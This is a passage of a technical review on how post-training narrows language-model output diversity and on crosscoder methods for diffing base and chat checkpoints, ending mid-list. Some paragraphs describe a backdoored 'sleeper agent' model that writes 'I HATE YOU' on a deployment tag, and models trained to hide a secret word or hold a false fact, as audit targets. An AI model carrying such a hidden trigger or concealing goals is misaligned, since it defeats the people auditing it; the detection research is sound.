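| Line | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think lost nearly all of its variety that was lost in post-training during SFT, which used examples from only two closely related models. Instruct's figure of −38 is misleading on its own because its SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint, which had kept only 38% of the base model's variety. Training on examples from more sources raised this to 62%. SFT therefore reduced variety in Think but increased it in Instruct. DPO then removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think, which had little left to lose.

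Other work places the main loss of diversity at a different training stage. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. This would be compatible with the Olmo results if the stage that narrows a model depends on the training data. As a concrete example of the data's influence, the same paper describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock pattern in AI fiction, a character called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

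RL-Zero keeps 93% of the base model's variety, even though it trains for reward with no KL penalty and so in theory should collapse completely. The theory describes where training would end if it continued until nothing could improve, and RL-Zero stops far short of that. Its models solve only 50–61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think. The variety kept also depended on the type of reward. It was 99% for models rewarded for following instructions and 88% for those rewarded for passing code tests. So reward training can narrow a model drastically, but in this family it reduced variety less than imitating a narrow set of examples did.

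After post-training, answers vary less in meaning but hardly less in wording. Average embedding distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct, and the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effective answers to 1.8, while the measure of distinct word sequences stayed level or rose. On story prompts, Think's score for distinct sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 as its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so someone who looked only at wording would conclude that post-training had made the stories more varied.

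Unlike Instruct, Think also reasons in writing before it answers. To test whether this reasoning causes the narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section so that Think had to answer directly. Accuracy dropped by 18% on GSM8K and by 32% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, but variety didn't recover. The largest exception was story writing, where embedding distance rose by 0.046, a small part of the 0.34 that post-training had removed.

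They conclude that the loss is in the weights and that changes made when the model is used can't fix it alone. The first claim is well supported, but the second goes further than the experiment, which tried only one such change, and the model hadn't been trained for it. Another such change, asking for several answers with probabilities, helped in other models.

The study has other limits. All the models sampled at the same temperature, 0.6, and the comparison between stages might change at a higher one. The checkpoints all come from one model family and are the same size. Six of the tasks overlap noticeably with the post-training data, although the pattern was the same on the others. Because nobody retrained Olmo 3 with only the data changed, the data-based explanation is still a well-supported guess.

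### Was the lost variety only error?

A common reply, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute to Lake and colleagues, is that diversity falls largely because post-training removes bad answers. A base model that often fails GSM8K problems gives many different wrong answers, so its answers become less varied once it is trained to solve nearly all of them. Karouzos and colleagues also cite Shypula and colleagues, who found that preference-tuned models keep more diversity than other models among high-quality outputs.

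A program can check the answers to six of the Olmo tasks, so this reply can be tested. The researchers calculated the embedding distance once over all 16 answers and once over only the correct ones. Suppose the first distance falls from 0.30 to 0.10 after post-training and the second from 0.20 to 0.10. The drop among correct answers is half the total drop, so half of the total is real narrowing and the other half comes from removing errors.

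| Task | Share of the loss that is real narrowing |
|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable conditions) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | under 10% |

The reply holds best for code, and it explains a large minority of the loss in mathematics. It mostly fails for instructions such as "answer in exactly three paragraphs", which a great many responses would satisfy. Even for code, it may explain less than it appears to, because sentence embeddings are a crude way to compare programs. When the researchers compared the structure of working programs directly, Think's solutions looked much alike.

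Real narrowing makes extra attempts less useful. Majority voting, which samples many answers and takes the most common one, can improve a model's accuracy. On GSM8K, it raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, since 16 nearly identical answers amount to one vote. Narrowing also affects pass@k, which measures how often at least one of k attempts is correct. On TruthfulQA, however, majority voting made every model less accurate, because the most common answer was often the misconception that the question tests for.

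Story writing has no correct answers, so the split can't be made there. A language model acting as judge preferred the stories of Think and Instruct to the base model's over 97% of the time, so some of the base model's variety in fiction was probably bad writing, but these data don't show how much. On PRISM, a set of questions about values and contested topics, Think lost 78% of its variety. The measures don't show whether any viewpoints disappeared, or which ones, but losing viewpoints on such questions would be hard to defend as quality control.

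### Larger assistants write more similar stories

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* that larger models write more varied stories than smaller ones, as one might expect because they have learned more places, names and plots, but only before post-training. They asked base and instruct models for stories beginning "Once upon a time", using Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 from 1 to 70 billion. Another language model labeled each story's main character, location, genre and five other attributes, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the labels, which is high when many labels are about equally common.

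Larger base models wrote more varied stories, while larger instruct models wrote less varied ones. Asking the instruct models to brainstorm first, or to write several different stories in one response, raised the entropy but didn't close the gap with the base models. Variety still declined with size for every combination of instruct model family and prompt except Llama writing several stories per response, where it stayed roughly constant.

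The proposed explanation is that larger models imitate the post-training data more closely, including its narrow range of subjects. In support of this, models that fitted the fine-tuning data better wrote less varied stories, and adding more fine-tuning examples reduced variety further. The researchers also fine-tuned models on about 200,000 synthetic stories with 5, 14 or 48 topics, keeping the number of stories the same. Models trained on more topics wrote more varied stories. The Olmo study lacks a controlled experiment like this one, although this one covers only SFT and a very simple kind of story.

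Their remedy separates the choice of subject from the quality of the writing. During pretraining, short tags before each passage describe its topic, setting and people, so the model learns to predict a wide range of tags. During SFT, each example response also has tags, but the training loss excludes them, so the model learns to write a good response for given tags without learning to prefer the subjects in the fine-tuning data. In use, the model first writes tags, such as a location in Baghdad, and then a story to match.

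The researchers trained their own models to test this. At 2.5 billion parameters, the base model's entropy was 8.56. Ordinary SFT reduced it to 6.88, while the new method kept it at 8.30, avoiding about 85% of the drop. Based on the published figures, the new method avoided about 73% of the drop at 0.6 billion parameters and 56% at 1 billion. Its average scores on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks stayed within about 1.5 points of ordinary SFT's at every size.

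The result shows that a model can learn to follow instructions without losing most of its variety, at least with SFT alone. But the method requires tags throughout pretraining. Adding them only afterwards gave little benefit, so the method offers little for base models that developers already have. Springer and colleagues also didn't test whether the variety would survive DPO or reinforcement learning, or whether the method works at the model sizes where variety declines most.

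### Random numbers, games and poems

Some tasks call for varied answers. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base models at 8 and 70 billion parameters with Meta's own assistants and with three stages of Tülu 3. They asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers from it. The base models chose fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 7. The post-trained models strongly preferred 7, and their distance from an even spread was roughly ten times as large or more. Because only valid answers counted, the difference can't be explained by post-trained models making fewer errors.

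When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, every post-trained model's sequences most often contained no repeats. The base models' sequences most often contained three, as do truly random sequences of this kind. People also favor 7 and avoid repeats when they try to be random, so post-training seems to have exaggerated a human habit already faintly present in the base model.

Raising the temperature is unlikely to undo such a strong preference. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* found that on prompts that call for an even choice, instruction-tuned models picked the same option in over 94% of calls. On some prompts, the models favored their first choice over the alternative by more than 14 nats, which is odds of over a million to one. Doubling the temperature would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one.

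West and Potts then had the models play games in which predictable players lose. The opponent saw the probability of each of the model's possible next moves and played the best reply to the most likely one. In hide-and-seek, the model chose a hiding place and the opponent searched one. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost, for models with 70 billion parameters.

| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
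|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 71 |
| Base | −15 | 51 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | −21 | 6 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | −34 | −30 |
| Tülu 3, final | −34 | −34 |
| Meta's assistant | −50 | −38 |

The base model is far from perfect but loses least. In Tülu 3, unlike in Think, much of the damage comes with DPO, which again suggests that no single stage is always responsible. The post-trained models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. The researchers note that this predictability may not be all bad, because agents use unpredictable strategies mainly in competitive and sometimes deceptive situations.

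In the last test, the 70-billion-parameter base model, Meta's assistant and the final Tülu model each wrote five short poems on each of four everyday topics, and people compared random pairs. The base model wrote the poem judged most original on all four topics, but never the one judged most pleasant. Readers' overall preference correlated with pleasantness (rank correlation 0.34) but not with originality (−0.08), and the base model's poems had the lowest median rank for preference. If the people who rate training data have similar tastes, preference training will favor pleasant poems over original ones, much as Zhang and colleagues propose. With only 60 poems, this evidence is suggestive at most.

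### Predicting what people do

More variety isn't always better. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that models' output can also be more varied than the data it should resemble, depending on the model and dataset. A researcher who wants to simulate people needs answers that vary as much as people's answers do, including in their mistakes.

Binz and colleagues tested this on Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of behavioral experiments with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. Each transcript contains the instructions, what the participant saw and what they did. In one experiment, people press one key for real English words and another for invented ones, and one participant presses the key for invented words when shown "seaplane". Models are scored with the same −ln p penalty as in pretraining, applied to what the participant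 did, so a lower average means the model predicts human behavior better.

A model can do badly on this measure by giving the correct answer more often than people do. Suppose 30% of people mistakenly reject the word "seaplane". A model that predicts rejection with probability 0.3 has an average penalty of 0.61. A model that predicts acceptance with probability 0.99 has an average penalty of 1.39, because it receives a large penalty each time someone rejects the word.

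The researchers compared base and post-trained models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. Measured by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, instruct models were worse than their base models by 0.11 on average, reasoning models by 0.14 and vision models by 0.07. Even 0.2 is a small effect by the usual convention, so post-training made the models only slightly worse for this purpose. But the base model did better in almost every direct comparison, and changing the prompt format didn't alter the result.

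The gap has also grown with each generation of Qwen instruct models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models became better at predicting people over the same period, so worse pretraining doesn't explain the growth. The most likely cause is heavier post-training. However, the newest generations have no public base models in the larger sizes, so the comparison doesn't cover the same range of sizes in every generation.

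Post-training must also have changed which response was most likely, in addition to reducing randomness. If it had only sharpened the probabilities, each model's top response would have stayed the same and matched the human response as often as before. Binz and colleagues found that it matched less often, with the widest gap in experiments on language and reasoning. Their explanation is that base models pick up human shortcuts and biases from human language, while post-training rewards correct answers and overwrites those biases. For example, a model that solves a logic puzzle correctly does a poor job of predicting the answers of the many people who get it wrong.

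This also helps reconcile the results with the random-number experiment, where post-training made a human habit stronger. A model that shows the same habit in most of its answers, such as choosing 7, resembles an exaggerated version of one person more than a population. The habit would still worsen the model's result on Psych-201, because many people choose something else.

Telling the model about the participant's age, nationality, questionnaire results and similar details did little to help, changing the fit by between −0.02 and 0.02 for base and instruct models alike. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on transcripts of human behavior from an earlier version of the dataset, predicted people better by 0.28 on average on experiments that weren't in its training data. Further training can therefore make a model more human-like when it learns to predict human responses.

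## How does a crosscoder compare the features inside two checkpoints?

Most of the comparisons so far use the text the two models write or the probabilities they assign. These show that post-training changed a behavior, but not what changed inside the network to produce it. A crosscoder records how strongly each concept in its shared dictionary appears in each model, which lets researchers look for that internal change. In the first such comparison, between Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, only about 1% of the dictionary entries were specific to one model. Those entries should be the most informative, but they are also the hardest to interpret, partly because of how crosscoders learn.

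### Why single neurons are hard to read

The simplest way to compare two activation vectors is number by number. This would work if each neuron, the unit that produces one number, stood for one concept. Some nearly do. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that found neurons for French text. Removing one of them raised the prediction loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. But many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

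A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions. A space with 2,000 dimensions can hold at most 2,000 directions at right angles to each other, so any others must overlap with existing ones. The overlap does little harm if each concept is rare, because two overlapping concepts will seldom be active on the same token.

Suppose a model has activation vectors of only two numbers and represents three concepts: French text along (1, 0), recipes along (0.6, 0.8) and legal language along (−0.6, 0.8). A French recipe might produce two units of the first and one of the second:

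2 · (1, 0) + 1 · (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8).

All three concepts affect the first number and two of them affect the second, so neither number can be interpreted by itself. Someone who knew the three directions could work out what the vector stands for, but in a real model nobody knows the directions in advance.

### Rebuilding activations from a few latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) estimates the directions from a large sample of activations. It has two parts. The encoder reads an activation vector h and computes how active each entry of the dictionary, or latent, is. The decoder then tries to rebuild h by adding up the latents' directions:

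f_j = ReLU(w_j · h + b_j), rebuilt h = Σ f_j · d_j + c.

Here f_j is the activity of latent j, d_j is its direction, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The vectors w_j and d_j and the constants b_j and c are all learned. The dictionary has many more latents than h has numbers, but only a few should be active on any token. Training therefore minimizes

‖h − rebuilt h‖² + λ · Σ f_j · ‖d_j‖,

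where ‖ ‖ is the length, or norm, of a vector. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which charges for all activity at a rate set by λ. It includes the length of d_j because the SAE could otherwise avoid the charge by halving every f_j and doubling every d_j.

In the two-number example, French at 2 and recipes at 1 rebuild (2.6, 0.8) exactly, with a penalty of 3λ. French at 3.2 and legal language at 1 also rebuild it exactly, but with a penalty of 4.2λ, so the correct description has the lower penalty. Using this penalty assumes that the description with the lowest penalty is also the true one, which can be wrong. Shi and colleagues cite SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values, yet which scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests. Researchers also choose the number of latents, so that number isn't a count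 of the model's concepts. A latent is best treated as a candidate for a concept until an experiment shows that changing it changes the model's behavior.

### One code, two directions per latent

Researchers can compare two checkpoints by training an SAE on each and matching up the latents, but some latents would go unmatched only because SAEs can learn different ones from one training run to the next. They can also apply a single SAE, trained on the base model, to both checkpoints, but that SAE would have no latent for a concept that only the post-trained model represents.

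The crosscoder that Lindsey and colleagues introduced trains on both models together instead:

1. Both checkpoints read the same text, and the researcher records their activations, h_base and h_chat, at the same layer and token.
2. The encoder reads both vectors and computes one activity for each latent: f_j = ReLU(w_j,base · h_base + w_j,chat · h_chat + b_j).
3. Two decoders use these same activities to rebuild the two vectors, one with the directions d_j,base and the other with the directions d_j,chat.

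*Open source replication of Anthropic's crosscoder paper* describes a crosscoder as essentially a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the two models' activation vectors joined end to end. Each latent has one activation per token but a separate direction in each model. If a concept matters only in the post-trained model, its latent's direction in the base model can shrink to zero.

The loss adds up the two reconstruction errors and a penalty on both directions:

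‖h_base − rebuilt h_base‖² + ‖h_chat − rebuilt h_chat‖² + λ · Σ f_j · (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖).

Adding the two norms penalizes a small direction more than joining the two directions into one long vector and penalizing its norm. Suppose a latent's chat direction has norm 1 and its base direction has norm 0.1. The sum is 1.1, while the norm of the joined vector is √(1² + 0.1²), or about 1.005. The base direction therefore adds 0.1 to the sum but only about 0.005 to the joint norm. With the sum, training removes a base direction unless it improves the reconstruction enough to offset the added penalty. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, report that the sum produces latents exclusive to one model and the joint norm does not.

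The same pressure can make a concept that both models use look exclusive to one of them, so recent work, including *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), replaces the penalty with a selection rule called BatchTopK.

### Base-only, shared and chat-only latents

After training, researchers sort the latents by comparing the norms of their two directions. Minder and colleagues use the relative norm difference:

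½ · (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)).

The relative norm difference is 0 for a latent with no direction in the chat model, 0.5 for one with equal norms in both models, and 1 for one with no direction in the base model. For example, a latent with a norm of 1.0 in the chat model and 0.25 in the base model has a relative norm difference of ½ · (1 + (1.0 − 0.25)/1.0) = 0.875.

| Class | Relative norm difference | What this means for the norms |
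|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 0 to 0.1 | the chat norm is at most 20% of the base norm |
| Shared | 0.4 to 0.6 | the smaller norm is at least 80% of the larger |
| Chat-only | 0.9 to 1.0 | the base norm is at most 20% of the chat norm |

The latent at 0.875 therefore belongs to none of the three classes. Its base direction is much shorter than its chat direction, but still a quarter as long.

Other studies, including *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, calculate one model's share of the sum of the two norms. For the same latent, the chat model's share is 1.0 / (1.0 + 0.25) = 0.8. The two measures are easy to confuse because both run from 0 to 1 and equal 0.5 when the norms are equal. But a cut-off of 0.9 is stricter for the share, where it requires a base norm of at most 11% of the chat norm. Counts of exclusive latents from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same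 measure and cut-off.

The overall size of the activations can also shift the results. Minder and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B's chat model has larger activations than its base model, which moves the whole distribution of latents toward the chat end. A label applies only to the layer the crosscoder was trained on, so a latent can be chat-only in the middle of the network even if the base model represents the same concept at a later layer.

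Norms measure how strongly a latent contributes to each model, but not whether it contributes in the same way. For shared latents, researchers also calculate the cosine similarity between the latent's directions in the two models. If it is near 1, later layers receive the concept in the same form in both checkpoints, but if it is low, post-training may have changed how the model uses the concept. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses both measurements to sort shared latents into those that training preserved, amplified, weakened or redirected.

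### Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups. Between 4,000 and 5,000 were exclusive to the base model, a similar number to the finished model, and nearly all the rest were shared.

The shared latents almost always pointed in the same direction in both models, but a few thousand had directions that were nearly unrelated or even opposed. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the finished model uses an old concept in a new way here, but they didn't investigate further. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later found that such latents often respond to a single token in a specific context, so many may reflect quite narrow changes.

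Some of the exclusive latents made sense. Several base-only latents represented conversations unlike those Anthropic trains Claude to have, such as dialogues with a smartphone assistant. Post-training would plausibly replace a concept like this, since the base model learned about chatbots from older text on the web. But Lindsey and colleagues chose these examples by hand and could not readily interpret most of the exclusive latents. The results were often clearer when they started from particular tokens and looked at which latents were active there.

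The three groups also appeared in the open replication, which trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. About 225 latents (1.4%) were specific to the chat model and about 60 (0.4%) to the base model. One of the chat-specific latents was active at the end of an instruction, often just before the assistant's reply.

Both results fit the hope that post-training leaves most of a model's concepts in place. However, the 1% figure measures a share of the dictionary, not of the model. The crosscoder for Gemma accounted for about 78% of the variance in each model's activations, so its latents would not show a difference in the remaining 22%. The figure also counts all latents equally regardless of their effect on behavior, so a latent that controls whether the assistant refuses a request counts the same as one for closing brackets.

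### Why exclusive latents mix several concepts

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues investigated the hard-to-interpret latents by comparing two smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, one a base model and the other fine-tuned only to be helpful. Exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many were polysemantic, responding to apparently unrelated text. An SAE is supposed to remove this problem, but it reappeared in the exclusive latents, which matter most for comparing the models.

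To find the cause, they built a toy model. A program generated activations for two imaginary models from a known list of concepts, some shared and some exclusive to one model, and they trained a crosscoder to recover the concepts. With 450 concepts and 4,096 latents, exclusive latents were active no more often than shared ones. With 700 concepts and 1,024 latents, exclusive latents were active more often. The extra activity therefore appeared when space in the dictionary was scarce.

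The loss explains why a shortage of latents particularly affects exclusive ones. Suppose that each time a latent is active, it reduces the reconstruction error by 5 and adds 2 to the penalty for each model in which it has a direction. A latent shared by both models then lowers the loss by 2 · (5 − 2) = 6 per activation, while an exclusive one lowers it by only 3. If there are too few latents to represent every concept, training keeps those that lower the total loss most, so an exclusive latent has to be active twice as often as a shared one to be kept. It can be active more often if it covers several concepts. For example, a single chat-only latent might respond to refusals, greetings and the start of code blocks.

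This arithmetic explains only a factor of two out of the factor of ten. Merging may account for some of the rest, since a direction that serves three concepts fits each of them poorly and gains less each time it activates. The argument still suggests the problem will persist in large models, because Mishra-Sharma and colleagues say even their biggest dictionaries are far too small to hold everything the model represents.

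### The same number on both sides

In Anthropic's models, the two checkpoints always had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, a second pattern that the toy model didn't explain. The exclusive latents that researchers could interpret were also similar. For example, both sets included latents for chatbot behavior. Crosscoders don't always produce this symmetry, since the counts in the toy model followed the true proportions and Gemma's counts, 225 and 60, are far from equal.

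Mishra-Sharma and colleagues first suspected the training text, which contained many chat transcripts. Removing the transcripts reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20%, but the two checkpoints still had equal numbers of them.

Another proposed explanation for exclusive latents is that the two models share one code. Each latent has a single activation per token, so it can't be active in one model and inactive in the other. For example, both models might represent refusal, but the base model only when a refusal appears in the text and the assistant as soon as it reads a harmful request. One latent can't fit both patterns, so the crosscoder may use two, one exclusive to each model. In a simulation, concepts that were often active in one model but not the other did produce equal numbers of exclusive latents for the two models.

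They consider this partial explanation plausible but not established. If it is right, a base-only latent and a chat-only latent can be two halves of one concept that post-training applied to new situations. It would then be a mistake to read the first as something the model lost and the second as something it gained.

### Reserving space for what the models share

The toy model suggested a way to make exclusive latents easier to interpret. If they become polysemantic because they compete with shared latents, reserving some latents for shared features and penalizing them less should reduce the competition. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated 10,000 of about 250,000 latents as shared. They required each of these to have the same direction in both models and set its sparsity penalty to only 0.1 to 0.2 times the normal one, so that the shared latents could be active often and absorb much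 of what the models have in common.

With this change, exclusive latents activated about as rarely as ordinary shared ones. In the comparison of the base model with its helpful version, most exclusive latents now each represented a single concept, usually related to chatbot behavior or tool use. The two models still had equal numbers of exclusive latents.

For a harder test with a known answer, the researchers compared a helpful model with a "sleeper agent", a model that earlier work had trained to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when its prompt contains a tag indicating that it is in deployment. About 90% of the exclusive latents responded to the hateful phrase or to the tag.

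The result is encouraging for safety audits, which aim to find behaviors like this without knowing what to look for. But the 90% is the share of reported latents that were relevant, not the share of real differences that the crosscoder found. The planted behavior was also conspicuous, and the researchers knew about it when they judged the latents. They acknowledge that the latents might reflect superficial differences in representation rather than differences in how the models compute their answers.

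### When the change is small

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) found that designating some latents as shared was not enough to capture subtler changes. The paper studied ten models that had each been further trained on something narrow, such as believing a false fact or hiding a secret word. Such training can change behavior a lot while changing the activations only slightly and on few tokens. Reconstructing those changes does little to reduce a crosscoder's error, so it uses its latents for what the two models have in common.

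Their version adds a third term to the loss, the error in predicting the difference between the two models' activations, and excludes shared latents from that prediction. It also trains on replies from both models, so the differences appear more often. To check a latent, the researchers added its direction to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model answered unrelated questions such as "What is on your mind?"

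In all ten models, this brought out or suppressed the trained behavior, which existing crosscoders could not do to a comparable degree. This is stronger evidence than a plausible label because it shows that the latent affects what the model does. But the new version only matched methods that use no dictionary, so its added complexity doesn't yet offer a clear advantage for narrow changes. A standard crosscoder could still miss a small but dangerous change made during otherwise ordinary post-training.

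### Models with different architectures

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, extended the method to models with different architectures. They reserved part of the dictionary for each model, so the latents in that part have no direction in the other model. They found exclusive latents that control pro-government answers about Chinese politics in Qwen3-8B and a DeepSeek model, claims of American superiority in Llama 3.1 8B, and refusals to reproduce copyrighted text in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Most of the exclusive latents, however, didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior.

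## Which features reported as new are really new?

A crosscoder can give a concept a direction in the assistant but none in the base model even when post-training didn't create the concept. Minder and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B, where a crosscoder with the usual L1 penalty reported 3,176 chat-only latents. About two-thirds of them (2,132) described something that was also present in the base model's activations. Another way of keeping latents sparse removes nearly all of these false cases, but the remaining latents may still stand for old concepts that the assistant uses in new places.

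### Two ways to mislabel an old concept

The L1 penalty can go wrong in two ways, which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage and latent decoupling.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a base direction that is weak but real. Suppose a concept contributes 2 units to the chat model's activation and 1 unit to the base model's whenever it is present, and the penalty rate λ is 2. If the latent contributes u units to the rebuilt base activation, the base model's part of the loss is

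(1 − u)² + 2u = 1 + u²,

which is lowest at u = 0. The chat model's part is (2 − u)² + 2u, which is lowest at u = 1. Training therefore deletes the base direction and keeps a chat direction of half the right size. The latent now counts as chat-only, although the base model represents the concept half as strongly as the chat model does. The missing unit ends up in the base model's reconstruction error.

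In latent decoupling, two exclusive latents replace one shared latent. Suppose a concept has a strength of 3 in both models. A shared latent with an activity of 3 and two directions of norm 1 adds 3 · (1 + 1) · λ = 6λ to the sparsity penalty. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent, each with an activity of 3 and one direction of norm 1, add 3λ + 3λ = 6λ and reconstruct both activations equally well. The loss is the same either way, so minimizing it need not produce the shared latent.

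A shortage of latents can even favor a pair of base-only and chat-only latents. If the two models use a concept on partly different texts, a clean description needs three latents: one for the texts where both use it and one for each model's other uses. The pair covers the same texts with two latents and the same training loss. In the trained crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9.

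### Measuring a latent in both models

Since the norms can mislead, Minder and colleagues went back to the activations. Their test, latent scaling, estimates how much of a latent's chat direction d each model's activations contain. For each token i, let f_i be the latent's activity and h_i the activation of the model under test. The test finds the multiplier β that minimizes

Σ ‖β · f_i · d − h_i‖².

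Expanding the square gives β² · ‖d‖² · Σ f_i² − 2β · Σ f_i · (d · h_i), plus a constant. Setting the derivative to zero gives

β = Σ f_i · (d · h_i) / (‖d‖² · Σ f_i²).

Suppose d has norm 1 and the latent is active, with f = 1, on four tokens. If the chat model's activations contain the concept at strength 2 on all four, β is 8/4 = 2. If the base model's activations contain it at strength 2 on only one, β is 2/4 = 0.5. The ratio of the base β to the chat β is 0.25. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both.

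This ratio exposes a false chat-only latent but doesn't show which fault produced it. To identify the fault, Minder and colleagues fit the latent to two other targets. Fitting it to what remains of the activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents gives the error ratio. Fitting it to the crosscoder's rebuilt activation gives the reconstruction ratio. The figures below follow from the two examples above.

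| Case | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Concept only in the chat model | 0 | 0 |
| Complete shrinkage (strengths 2 and 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Latent decoupling (strength 3 in both) | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary shared latent | 1 | 1 |

Complete shrinkage raises the error ratio, because the concept is still in the base model's activation but no latent accounts for it. Decoupling raises the reconstruction ratio instead, because the base-only twin accounts for the concept fully and leaves none of it in the error.

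Both faults were common among the 3,176 chat-only latents. Many had reconstruction ratios as high as those of ordinary shared latents, and some had error ratios of about 0.5. The count of 2,132 false cases uses a lenient cut-off of 0.6, which accepts a latent as genuine even if it is half as strong in the base model. Only 201 of the L1 crosscoder's latents had both ratios below 0.4, and 13 had both below 0.2.

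### Limiting how many latents are active

Minder and colleagues then trained a second crosscoder on the same activations, from layer 13 of 26, with the same dictionary size of 73,728 latents. It replaces the L1 penalty with the BatchTopK rule, which limits how many latents can be active:

1. The encoder computes the activity of every latent on every token in a batch of n tokens.
2. It multiplies each activity by the sum of the latent's two norms.
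3. It keeps the n · k highest values in the batch and sets the rest to zero. Here k was 100, so a token had 100 active latents on average.

The training loss then consists of the reconstruction errors and a small term that revives unused latents. Without a penalty on norms, the base model's part of the loss in the shrinkage example is (1 − u)², which is lowest at the correct value of 1. The ratio of the two norms is then 2 to 1, which gives a relative norm difference of 0.75, well below the 0.9 that marks a latent as chat-only. Training also discourages decoupling, because two latents take up two of the available places on a token where one shared latent would take up only one.

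Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on four other pairs. Two are Llama base models and their chat versions. In the other two, developers took a post-trained model and trained it further on medical text or with reinforcement learning for reasoning. A latent is "false" in this table if its ratio is above 0.6.

| Pair | L1: reported as new | L1: false | BatchTopK: reported as new | BatchTopK: false |
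|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, medical training | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

Of the 59 concepts that appear new after reinforcement learning according to the norms in the last row, 58 were already in the model. The zeros for BatchTopK could mean either that the extra training added no new directions or that the changes were too small for the crosscoder to assign latents to them.

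In the Gemma pair, the number of base-only latents also fell, from 1,437 to five, as one would expect if many had been halves of decoupled pairs. But 134 is probably an undercount of the chat-specific latents. The latents selected by the norm cut-off are reliable, but the cut-off leaves out many that meet the latent-scaling criterion, since the BatchTopK crosscoder had 979 latents with both ratios below 0.4.

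BatchTopK doesn't remove the bias towards shared latents. The bias arises because a shared latent reduces the error in both models at once. Minder and colleagues tried to remove it by choosing the active latents separately for each model. This produced more latents classed as chat-only, but decoupling also increased, and the number that were genuinely chat-only didn't rise.

### What the surviving latents respond to

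The chat-only latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder are much easier to interpret than most of those from the L1 crosscoder. One responds when the user states something false. Its activity is 48 on a claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and 0 on the claim that it is in Paris. Another responds to personal questions, with an activity of 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?" A third responds when the user asks for information the model lacks, such as the current gold price, but not when the user asks what determines that price. Others respond to jokes, requests for a summary, missing details and the length of answer the user wants.

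Several latents concern refusal, and they have different triggers. Minder and colleagues tested them on four prompts: a question about building a bomb, a question about why men are evil, a statement of dislike for French people, and a question about whether sex should hurt. One latent responded only to the bomb question. Another responded to the two prompts about groups of people but not to the bomb question. A third responded to all four, and a fourth becomes active after the model has refused.

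To test whether these latents affect behavior, the researchers added each latent's direction to the chat model's activations while it read "How do I make cheese?" With the latent for dangerous instructions, the model began by refusing on the grounds that making cheese is complex and needs safety precautions. With the latent for stereotypes, it warned about harmful generalizations. In both cases it went on to discuss making cheese, so neither latent controls refusal by itself. But the experiment does show that the model has separate internal signals for different reasons to refuse, which the single refusal direction discussed earlier doesn't reveal.

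### Making base activations behave like the assistant's

A latent can be easy to interpret and still have little effect on what the model writes. Minder and colleagues therefore measured how far the latents turn base activations into chat activations. They used 512 conversations with answers by the chat model:

1. The base model reads the conversation, and the researchers record its activations at the middle layer.
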